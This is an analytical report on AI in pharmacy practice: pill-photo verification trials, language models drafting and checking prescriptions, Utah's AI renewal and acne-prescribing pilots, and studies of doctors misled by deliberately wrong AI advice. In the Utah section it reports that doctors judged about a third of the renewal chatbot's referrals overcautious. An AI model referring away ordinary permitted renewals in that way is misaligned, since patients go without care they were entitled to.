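| Who decides | Wrong bottles caught | Correct bottles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 81% | 5.4% |
| AI's advice alone | 92% | 21% |
| Pharmacist with boxes only | 91% | 4.6% |
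| Pharmacist with histogram | 95% | 7.5% |

Pharmacists with the boxes caught about as many errors as they would have by obeying the AI every time. They caught 23 wrong bottles that the AI had approved, but approved 27 that it had rightly rejected. They judged correct bottles better than the AI did, cutting its false alarms by nearly four fifths.

In this group, the pharmacists let 34 wrong bottles through, 27 of which the AI had flagged. In the histogram group, they let 18 through, 13 of which it had flagged. So they were more often wrong because they dismissed good advice than because they followed bad advice. This is partly because the AI rejected 11 times as many wrong bottles as it approved, but an accurate AI will normally reject far more than it approves.

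The histogram group caught more errors and also raised more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates a person's ability to tell wrong from right from their readiness to reject. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. From the totals above, d′ is about 2.5 for unaided pharmacists, 3.0 with the boxes and 3.1 with the histogram. The advice helped the two groups to distinguish the bottles about equally well, and the main effect of the histogram was to make pharmacists readier to reject. Lester and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists cautious.

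That explanation doesn't fit every result. When the AI wrongly rejected a correct bottle, the histogram group was less likely to accept the rejection. When the AI approved a correct bottle, according to Kim and colleagues, the histogram was always a solid green bar, which indicated near-perfect confidence. Oddly, pharmacists with the histogram rejected 5.9% of these bottles, while those without it rejected only 0.8%. With 15 people in a group, one or two who rejected many bottles could account for much of the difference.

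The groups also differed in age and experience. Pharmacists who had only the boxes averaged 43 years old, compared with 36 for the histogram group, and five of them had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one. Age could explain why the histogram group was faster in all four situations, since younger people may click faster. Everyone had also checked 100 bottles unaided, which could have shown whether one group was faster to begin with, but the paper reports those results for all 30 pharmacists together.

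The time saving from the histogram, if real, is small. In the most common case in practice, a correct bottle that the AI approves, pharmacists were about a quarter of a second faster with the histogram than with the boxes alone. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so this would save it about five minutes a week. Pharmacists were no faster with the boxes alone than with no AI.

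### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the pharmacists' eyes during the same experiment. Without help, pharmacists usually looked first at the reference photograph and last at the filled bottle. With either form of help, they began with the AI's boxes about 42% of the time. In those cases, they saw the advice before the pills, which could have led them to look for what the AI had indicated was there.

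Pharmacists with the boxes still looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.80 seconds, the same as pharmacists working without the AI. With the histogram, the median was 0.92 seconds. Tsai and colleagues suggest that overreliance might explain why the time was shorter with the boxes than with the histogram, but overreliance should also have made it shorter than the unaided time.

When the advice was wrong, pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 seconds when it was right, and spent longer on the reference photograph. Tsai and colleagues treat this as extra mental work caused by unhelpful advice. It could equally mean that pharmacists were checking properly, since 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were rejections of correctly filled bottles, and a pharmacist who sees a red cross beside an apparently correct pill ought to look again.

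Half the time, pharmacists who had the histogram looked at it last before deciding. They may have used it to judge how much to trust the boxes. But the AI's displays were at the bottom right of the screen, where someone reading across and down would tend to finish anyway.

The eye-tracking results seem to conflict with the decision times, because the histogram group looked at the pills for longer but decided faster. However, the tracker captured only part of the decision time, since the typical looking times for all the pictures and displays add up to less than two seconds and decisions took about five. Tsai and colleagues also excluded about 13% of trials because the readings were extreme. The groups may have differed in the remaining seconds, when the pharmacists were moving their eyes, thinking or reaching for the mouse.

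### Trust and what people did

After each decision with AI help, pharmacists learned whether they had been right and moved a slider to show how much they trusted the AI. Kim and colleagues (2025) report that pharmacists who had the histogram trusted the AI more at the end. A one-sided test, which checks only for an increase, gave a P value of 0.04. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Average trust over the whole session was 77 out of 100 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

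The age gap between the groups probably doesn't explain the higher trust. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) reports on a study of 99 pharmacists in which those with more than 21 years' experience were more willing to trust automation. The histogram group was younger, so based on that finding it should have trusted the AI less.

Pharmacists' trust in the AI fell after it made mistakes, and mistakes changed their trust more than correct advice did. Trust fell most when the AI approved a wrong drug and showed a confident-looking histogram. Surprisingly, pharmacists who saw the histogram also lost trust when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug. In 16 of those 22 cases, the bars were scattered and multicoloured. One pharmacist said that seeing red in the histogram "made me double check and decreased my confidence".

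For a safety device, the first reaction is good but the second is strange, because the program had rightly signalled that something needed a closer look. The loss of trust doesn't seem to have done any harm, since the same group followed 96% of those correct rejections, more than the group whose trust rose after them. Trust ratings evidently don't measure how far people rely on advice, and a designer who aimed only for higher ratings might remove the warnings that helped most.

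The pharmacists in the experiment tended to trust automation from the start, averaging 72 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in machines in general. People who volunteer for an AI study may view AI more favourably than their colleagues do. In a survey by the Royal College of Pharmacy in Britain, most respondents had worries about AI, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice*. However, hospital pharmacists were over-represented in the survey.

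Some participants found the histogram hard to read. One thought it would be "a little bit too much" for people who are less comfortable with statistics, while another was sceptical at first but came to trust it after seeing more examples. A single line of text such as "uncertain: check the imprint" might give the same warning and be easier to read, but the researchers did not test one.

### Advice before or after the pharmacist decides

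The second experiment changed the timing of the advice. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists checked 100 bottles with no help, 100 with the AI's boxes on screen from the start, and 100 with advice only if the AI's answer differed from their decision. In that case, a message asked the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision. The AI's accuracy was again about 79%. This time the software drew each pharmacist's bottles at random from a pool of 300, which removed one weakness of the first experiment.

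Advice that comes first can leave the pharmacist stuck on a wrong idea, while advice that comes afterwards may arrive when the pharmacist is already committed. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite disagreed about which timing works better. Doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came second, but veterinary radiologists did worse that way and rarely changed their minds.

The September 2026 paper covers only trust. Trust ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points after a disagreement message, 6.1 points when the advice was on screen from the start, and 2.8 points when the AI silently agreed. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that interrupting people with disagreement strongly influences trust.

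A simpler explanation for most of the difference is how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong in 81% of the disagreement messages, 18% of the cases with advice from the start and 1% of the silent agreements. Trust moved by an average of 15.8 points after wrong advice of any kind and 3.0 points after correct advice. From these figures alone, one would expect movements of about 13, 5 and 3 points respectively, which is close to what the researchers found. The interruption itself seems to have had little additional effect on trust.

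The AI's messages were wrong so often because the pharmacists were better at recognising correct bottles. When a checker who is nearly always right disagrees with an AI that is right four times in five, the AI is usually wrong. The AI was right in 194 of the 1,031 disagreements, so a pharmacist who always deferred to it would have made far more mistakes than one who ignored its messages.

Kim and colleagues report that trust fell by about two points more when a message wrongly challenged a correct bottle than when the same bad advice was there from the start. However, the paper's table of results doesn't match its design. Each pharmacist should have seen 16 correct bottles that the AI rejected and 5 wrong ones that it approved, which would give about 800 ratings of wrong rejections and 250 of wrong approvals. The table shows 76 and 800. The labels or the counts appear to be swapped, but even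 after swapping them back, there are only 76 ratings of wrong approvals instead of about 250. It is therefore unclear which kind of mistake the two-point difference belongs to.

### How often both checkers missed the same error

In the disagreement condition, pharmacists made their first decision before seeing any advice, so those decisions measure unaided checking. If the counts are read as swapped, pharmacists caught 1,018 of 1,135 wrong bottles (90%) and rejected 3.5% of correct ones, a result the paper doesn't discuss.

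This is much better than the 81% in the first experiment. The feedback after each decision may have helped, and the pharmacists and photographs were different. But if 90% is closer to the true rate, the boxes in the first experiment added almost nothing to detection, and the histogram added about five percentage points.

Pharmacists caught 91% of the wrong bottles that the AI would also have caught, but only 76% (68 of 90) of those it would have approved. That left 22 wrong bottles that both missed, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent.

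According to the researchers, 93% of the AI's mistakes came from confusing two products of the same colour and shape. Pharmacists also find such pairs harder to tell apart, so the AI probably helps least where they most need help. It would still have caught 95 of the 117 errors that pharmacists missed at first.

With correct bottles, the pharmacists' errors appear independent of the AI's. Pharmacists accepted about 96% of correct bottles whether or not the AI would have rejected them. Whatever in the photographs caused the AI's errors apparently didn't mislead people, which would explain how pharmacists in the first experiment could overrule so many false alarms.

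If pharmacists had judged every disagreement correctly, they would have caught 98% of the wrong bottles. Kim and colleagues don't report how often pharmacists changed a decision after a message, or in which direction. The copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah (2024), a website about clinical trials, lists accuracy and reaction time among the primary outcomes. The official registry posted results in November 2025. The journal page for *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025) includes the 2026 trust paper in its list of later papers that cite the first experiment, but no companion paper on accuracy.

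### What happens when errors are rare

In the first experiment, the AI rejected 38 of every 100 bottles, and 22 of these (58%) held the wrong drug. In an ordinary pharmacy, wrong bottles would be far rarer and the AI far more accurate. The share of rejections that are real errors would be

p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of bottles that are wrong, d is the AI's detection rate and f is its false alarm rate. Suppose 1 bottle in 1,000 is wrong and the AI is right 98.5% of the time about both kinds of bottle. In 100,000 bottles, it would reject about 99 wrong ones and 1,499 correct ones, so only 6% of its rejections would be real errors.

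The table below repeats the calculation for other error rates, including two published ones. A study cited in the 2021 paper found wrong drugs, strengths or labels in 0.25% of prescriptions, and the 2025 paper cites a rate of 1.5% for all dispensing errors.

| Share of bottles that are wrong | Real errors rejected, per 100,000 bottles | Correct bottles rejected | Share of rejections that are real |
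|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,478 | 1,478 | 50% |
| 0.25% | 246 | 1,496 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,499 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,500 | 0.7% |

The last row might apply to an accurate robot. Pharmacists would then see about 150 false alarms for each real error.

These figures resemble those for drug safety alerts, which pharmacists override more than nine times in ten, but the AI's rejections would take much less work. At 1 error in 1,000, the average community pharmacy would see about 19 rejections a week, and one would be a real error. The pharmacists who had only the boxes took about nine seconds over a wrongly rejected bottle, so the 18 false alarms would take less than three minutes a week. A pharmacist can also resolve a rejection by looking at the pills, whereas a drug interaction may require a phone call to a doctor. The time is a minor objection to using the AI, but a more serious one could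 be that pharmacists get into the habit of dismissing its rejections.

Habit matters because nearly all the errors that still got through would be bottles the AI had rejected and pharmacists had accepted anyway. Of every 100 wrong bottles, the AI would reject 98 or 99. If pharmacists in practice behaved like those who had only the boxes, they would let about 8 of these through and catch most of the one or two that the AI approved. If they grew so used to false alarms that they dismissed one correct rejection in five, they would catch about 80% of errors, no more than the unaided pharmacists in the first experiment.

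Messages that appear only after a pharmacist has accepted a bottle would be correct even less often. If the pharmacist has already caught 90% of the errors, the AI has few left to find but almost as many correct bottles to flag by mistake. At 1 error in 1,000, fewer than one in a hundred of these messages would be justified. Kim and colleagues suggest showing a message only when the AI is very confident, but it would then miss some look-alikes, which are the errors it tends to be unsure about.

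The histogram's trade-off would also be worse when errors are rarer. In the experiment, the histogram led to roughly two extra false alarms for each extra error caught. If the same percentages held at 1 error in 1,000, it would lead to nearly 700 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. Pharmacists would probably reject less readily as they found fewer errors, which would reduce the false alarms but perhaps also the number of errors caught.

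Wrong approvals, which worried the researchers most, would become very rare. A pharmacist in the experiment saw two in 100 bottles. If 1 bottle in 1,000 were filled wrongly and the AI were 98.5% accurate, the average community pharmacy would see one about once a year, after about 60,000 correct approvals. Neither experiment can show how carefully a pharmacist would be checking by then. In the second experiment, a mistake changed trust about five times as much as correct advice did, so frequent mistakes limited trust. At 98.5% accuracy, the AI would give about 66 correct answers for each mistake, so trust would have plenty of time to recover.

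Pharmacies might also question whether a pharmacist needs to look at the bottles the AI approves. If pharmacists checked only the AI's rejections, they would look at about 1,600 bottles in 100,000. If they dismissed the same 8% of correct rejections, 9 or 10 of the 100 errors would get through, about as many as in the second experiment when pharmacists checked every bottle without the AI. Texas already lets an automated device do the final check under certain conditions.

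This comparison assumes that the AI would catch 98.5% of real fill errors. But 98.5% is how often the program correctly names the product in a photograph, and the experiments didn't measure how many fill errors it would catch. It might catch more, because when it misidentifies a wrong pill, the result is usually still a rejection, as happened three times in the first experiment. It might also catch fewer, because staff are especially likely to confuse the same look-alikes that the program does. All the photographs came from one mail-order pharmacy, and unusual backgrounds were far more common among the early version's mistakes than among its correct answers. The program could therefore make more mistakes at a pharmacy with different bottles or lighting.

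Pharmacists would also get less feedback in practice than in the experiments, where they learned after every AI-assisted decision whether the bottle had been correctly filled. In a pharmacy, someone who wrongly overrules the AI usually isn't told, and may count the AI's rejection of the bottle as another false alarm. The AI would then seem less reliable than it is, and the pharmacist would have more reason to ignore it next time.

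A pharmacy that checks photographs could easily supply some of this feedback. It could mix photographs of known wrong fills with those of the day's prescriptions and tell pharmacists immediately if they approved one, without putting a wrong bottle near a patient. It could also include photographs that the AI is known to get wrong, to measure how often its pharmacists miss the same errors.

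## Language models that write, check and issue prescriptions

The pill-recognising AI checked only whether a product matched its order. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, can help write or check the order itself. Amazon's online pharmacy has used one to draft dosing directions, and researchers have tested others as a second check for prescribing errors. In Utah, AI programs began renewing prescriptions in January 2026 and writing new ones in October, under rules that reduce doctors' review in stages.

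### Drafting dosing directions

Doctors often write directions in shorthand, and pharmacy staff turn them into a sentence for the label. If someone types "twice a day" instead of "once a day", a barcode scan won't catch the error, because the product is correct.

*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system Amazon Pharmacy built for this step. The researchers trained a language model on 1,000 expert-labelled directions to pick out the core parts, such as dose and frequency. MEDIC then uses pharmacy rules to assemble those parts into a full direction, with guardrails meant to stop unsafe ones. Because the model only picks out parts, it has less opportunity to invent a dose than a model that writes the whole direction.

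The researchers tested MEDIC and other models on 1,200 expert-reviewed prescriptions and counted near misses, which are errors that staff would catch and correct before the medicine reached the patient. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced about 1.5 times as many as MEDIC, and general-purpose language models about 4.4 times as many. When the pharmacy tried MEDIC in its live system, near misses fell by 33%.

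A near miss is an error that somebody caught, so the one-third fall in near misses in live use could mean that staff made fewer errors or that pharmacists caught fewer of them. Suppose staff used to make 100 errors and pharmacists caught 90. If MEDIC cuts the errors to 67 and pharmacists still catch 90%, there will be 60 near misses, and 7 errors will reach patients instead of 10. If staff still make 100 errors but pharmacists trust the neat machine-written text and catch only 60, there will also be 60 near misses, but 40 errors will reach patients. The test on expert-reviewed prescriptions makes the first explanation much more likely, though it doesn't show how carefully pharmacists read the drafts.

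The general-purpose models in that comparison are now several generations old, so the 4.4 is a poor guide to current ones. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (2026) tested models on longer instructions, which 62 health professionals scored. ChatGPT-4.0 had a median score of 88.4, compared with 66.5 for a small model from Meta and 79.9 for the same model when it could consult the drug leaflets. The improvement from the leaflets could be due to chance. High scores for clarity also have a drawback, since whoever checks the draft may miss a wrong dose more easily in a fluent sentence than in a garbled one.

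### Flagging prescribing errors

A language model can also help pharmacists verify orders by reading the patient's details and listing possible problems for them to judge. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 91 error scenarios from 16 medical specialties. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, pharmacists working with the model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, and the model alone did worse than the pharmacists.

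If the 32% increase is relative, pharmacists alone missed at least about 24% of the problems, because 1.32 times any share above 76% would exceed 100%. The model must have found some of the problems they missed, even though it found fewer in total. By contrast, the pharmacists and the AI in the pill experiments tended to miss the same look-alike tablets, so a language model may check orders more independently of pharmacists than image recognition checks products.

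A net gain can hide errors that the model caused. Suppose pharmacists find 50 of 100 problems alone and 66 with the model. With the model, they may have found the same 50 and 16 more, or they may have found 24 new ones and missed 8 of the original 50 because the model's list seemed complete. The second case involves automation bias. The scenarios were also built around errors, so the pharmacists had far more to find than on an ordinary day.

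*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026), a crossover study from China, also treats the model as support for the pharmacist, who is responsible for reviewing prescriptions under Chinese rules. According to its introduction, language models still fall short of pharmacists' expertise. That judgement is based on studies of older models, and the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

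An earlier Chinese system shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between an AI and its human checker. *Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* describes an online hospital where AI screened prescriptions first. In May 2022, the AI passed 83.65% of them. Pharmacists rechecked all of these when dispensing and rejected none. Doctors changed about half of the rest themselves, and the other half passed after a pharmacist intervened. The prescriptions the system stopped included one for eye drops unsuitable for a patient with glaucoma.

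The pharmacists may have rejected no prescriptions that month because the AI let no bad ones through, or because they approved whatever it passed. Pharmacists who checked pill photographs without help wrongly rejected about 5% of correct bottles, so even careful checkers usually raise some false alarms. The lack of any rejections is therefore some reason to doubt that the pharmacists reviewing the AI's prescriptions checked them carefully.

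### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to a year, if the relevant regulator agrees. The company Doctronic launched a chatbot under such an agreement in January 2026 that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

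The patient proves their identity and answers questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

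In the first phase, a doctor had to approve every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, which come from a small sample. Out of every 100 requests:

- The chatbot recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to review them agreed with about 66 and wanted more information on the other 6 or 7.
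- A second doctor looked at those 6 or 7 and considered about 4 of the renewals appropriate.
- The chatbot referred 28 requests to a doctor. Doctors considered about 19 of these referrals appropriate and 9 overcautious.

The first doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first doctors approved, and wanted more information on 9% of them, another 6 renewals would have been in doubt.

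The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new stomach ulcer, both it and the doctor could approve a blood thinner without knowing about the ulcer, and the case would count as agreement. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

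About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A doctor was still approving every renewal at that time, so these results can't show how safe the AI will be when it sends renewals on its own.

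### New prescriptions for acne

Doctronic's chatbot continues a treatment that a clinician chose. On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI also makes the initial prescribing decision, for adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The app assesses the acne and, if appropriate, prescribes a topical treatment. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

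Both companies' plans move from full review to sampling:

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A doctor approves every renewal | Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Second stage | The AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards | The AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, up to 500 patients |
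| Third stage | Doctors review a random sample | Doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

The Doctronic column follows the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare instead reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. The Nolla column follows the company's announcement, which is quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

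To reach the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before its second stage. The state now requires 250 in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a large improvement, because 250 prescriptions across 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug.

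### What 100 or 500 cases can prove

Suppose doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 correct prescriptions therefore rule out error rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n cases without an error.

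| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still compatible | Wrong prescriptions in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. An error rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for a mild skin cream, and many doctors may do worse, but 1.2% would be alarming for a blood thinner. By comparison, an Ohio hospital that dispenses 5,000 doses a day by robot has to check 225,000 doses before it can switch to sampling.

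The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6% after 100 cases with no errors found, and to 1.2% after 500. Two independent reviewers should do better than one, but both may miss an error that the photographs don't show.

The pilot can advance even if doctors disagree with five of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, because it requires 95% agreement. If doctors would disagree with 7% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about a 29% chance of passing. The result also depends on how the company counts agreement. Doctronic's renewals would have failed a 95% test that counted only the first doctor's opinion, but passed one that counted agreement from either doctor.

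The requirement of no serious adverse events is weaker still, because acne creams seldom cause them. If a treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance in the first 500. Nolla expects its first stage to last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so harms that develop slowly could also appear too late to count.

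Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, and that the first 100 patients are "a chance to do it live". Ten thousand cases without an error would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.03%, provided they resembled real patients, but KSL doesn't give an error rate for the test cases.

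Early results also become less informative when a company changes its program. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because doctors had found many referrals overcautious. That could help patients, but the doctors reviewed a version that referred more people. Even if the program stays the same, 500 acne cases may include very few patients with an unusual skin colour, a rare disease or a rash that only looks like acne.

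Continued sampling can add to the evidence, though a 10% sample will miss most scattered errors. Nolla's rule that doctors also review every side effect should help them find some harmful errors sooner, but it won't help a patient whose cream doesn't work and who stops using the app.

### What the dispensing pharmacist still checks

Every prescription from the Utah pilots names a licensed doctor as the official prescriber. After the first stage of the pilots, that doctor may not see a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The pharmacist may then be the only licensed person to look at it before the patient takes the medicine.

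Most of the ordinary checks still work. The pharmacist can look for a wrong dose, an allergy, a duplicate or an interaction with another drug on file, and product verification doesn't change. But a pharmacist has never been able to tell from an order for acne cream whether the patient has acne, and could usually assume that a clinician had examined the patient. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share patients' data with pharmacies only as far as necessary to provide the prescription or care, so the pharmacist probably won't see the face scan.

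When an AI renews a prescription, the pharmacist who checks it may rely on much the same record as the AI. Doctronic's chatbot uses a national database of dispensed prescriptions and the patient's own answers. According to the policy memorandum, such a database lacks information found in a full health record, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that a specialist has stopped a drug. A community pharmacist usually can't see these either. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and the patient doesn't know, both the chatbot and the pharmacist may approve a dose that is now too high.

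A pharmacist has some information that the chatbot lacks because, as the memorandum acknowledges, the pharmacist may remember the patient and can talk to them face to face. Utah already lets pharmacists use their own records to give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, either for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed. The state takes this as evidence that renewing a drug with limited information is not new. But an emergency refill is meant to last until someone can reach the doctor, whereas a chatbot's renewals can take the doctor's place for longer.

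Pharmacists can question any of the AI's renewals. Healthesystems reports that the renewals are clearly marked as AI-generated and that pharmacists can refer them to a Doctronic doctor. Each company in the programme must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional. That professional may never have met the patient, but the company can pass on the original prescriber's details.

The state designed the renewal pilots to "change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works". This spares pharmacies extra work, but it also means the pharmacist's check gets no stronger when a doctor no longer reviews the renewal first. Calling the company takes time, and most of the Chicago pharmacies in the Tribune's test neither called the doctor nor warned the patient about a dangerous pair of drugs. The label might make pharmacists look harder at first, but if hundreds of AI renewals turn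 out to be fine, they may come to treat it like any other routine alert.

The state could learn how much this check contributes by counting the orders that pharmacists send back. The reporting section of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists monthly rates of agreement between the AI and doctors, but not pharmacists' referrals.

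### The argument over the pilots

The developers' main argument is that AI can improve access to care. In a company press release that Sunil quotes, Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said that AI will matter most when it gives people care they would otherwise go without. The policy memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and another that patients' failure to take their medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of that failure to difficulties in getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal wouldn't help them much. After three months, the state had no robust evidence that Doctronic's pilot benefited patients, because it had planned to measure most benefits later.

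Critics accept that access is a problem but consider a renewal a medical decision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board wrote that every refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (in The Philadelphia Inquirer) that patients' conditions have often changed after six months, and pointed out that the pilot's drug list included blood thinners. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged strong safeguards in a June letter to the board. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

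Much of this dispute depends on what the AI is replacing. The board compares it with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time. In its memorandum, the state compares it with ordinary practice, in which a doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. The state concedes that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. The AI's rate of agreement with the company's own doctors can't settle the question. A better test would send the same requests, including some known to be unsafe, to both the AI and ordinary practices, and count the unsafe renewals each approved.

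Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. At the time, the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's scientists, in which its diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 online consultations. Diagnosing a new complaint differs from deciding whether to continue a drug, so the result is weak evidence for or against the AI's ability to handle renewals. The state replies that it gathers such data through a supervised pilot, which is reasonable as long as doctors catch the AI's mistakes in the first stage.

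The criticism has led to changes. The state removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital from Doctronic's list. For blood thinners, the state proposed in its memorandum questions about bleeding before each refill, a first refill of 30 days and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and most claims were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Companies in the programme must now carry malpractice cover for the AI or self-insure.

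Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warns of "scope creep", where a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and Nolla is considering birth control and patients as young as 13. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence for any of these expansions, because the patients, drugs and possible harms would all differ.

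## Human review of AI outputs compared with the pharmacy check

Utah's pilots depend on doctors noticing when an AI has made a bad prescribing decision. Researchers have tested how well doctors catch such errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run a similar test on people who approve its coding agent's commands.

### Doctors given wrong advice

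A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, making the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Experience protected readers only in part. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

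*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the doctors in the group with errors got only about 62% of the other three right. Some of them never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

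The trial attributes the drop to automation bias, but it had no group working without AI. If the doctors would have got 62% of those cases right unaided, the same gap would appear without anyone being misled, because they missed out on good advice. Other studies do show that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

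Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. Their assistant, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then could revise each answer after seeing CORA's answer and citations. The published counts can be split by whether CORA was right.

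| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
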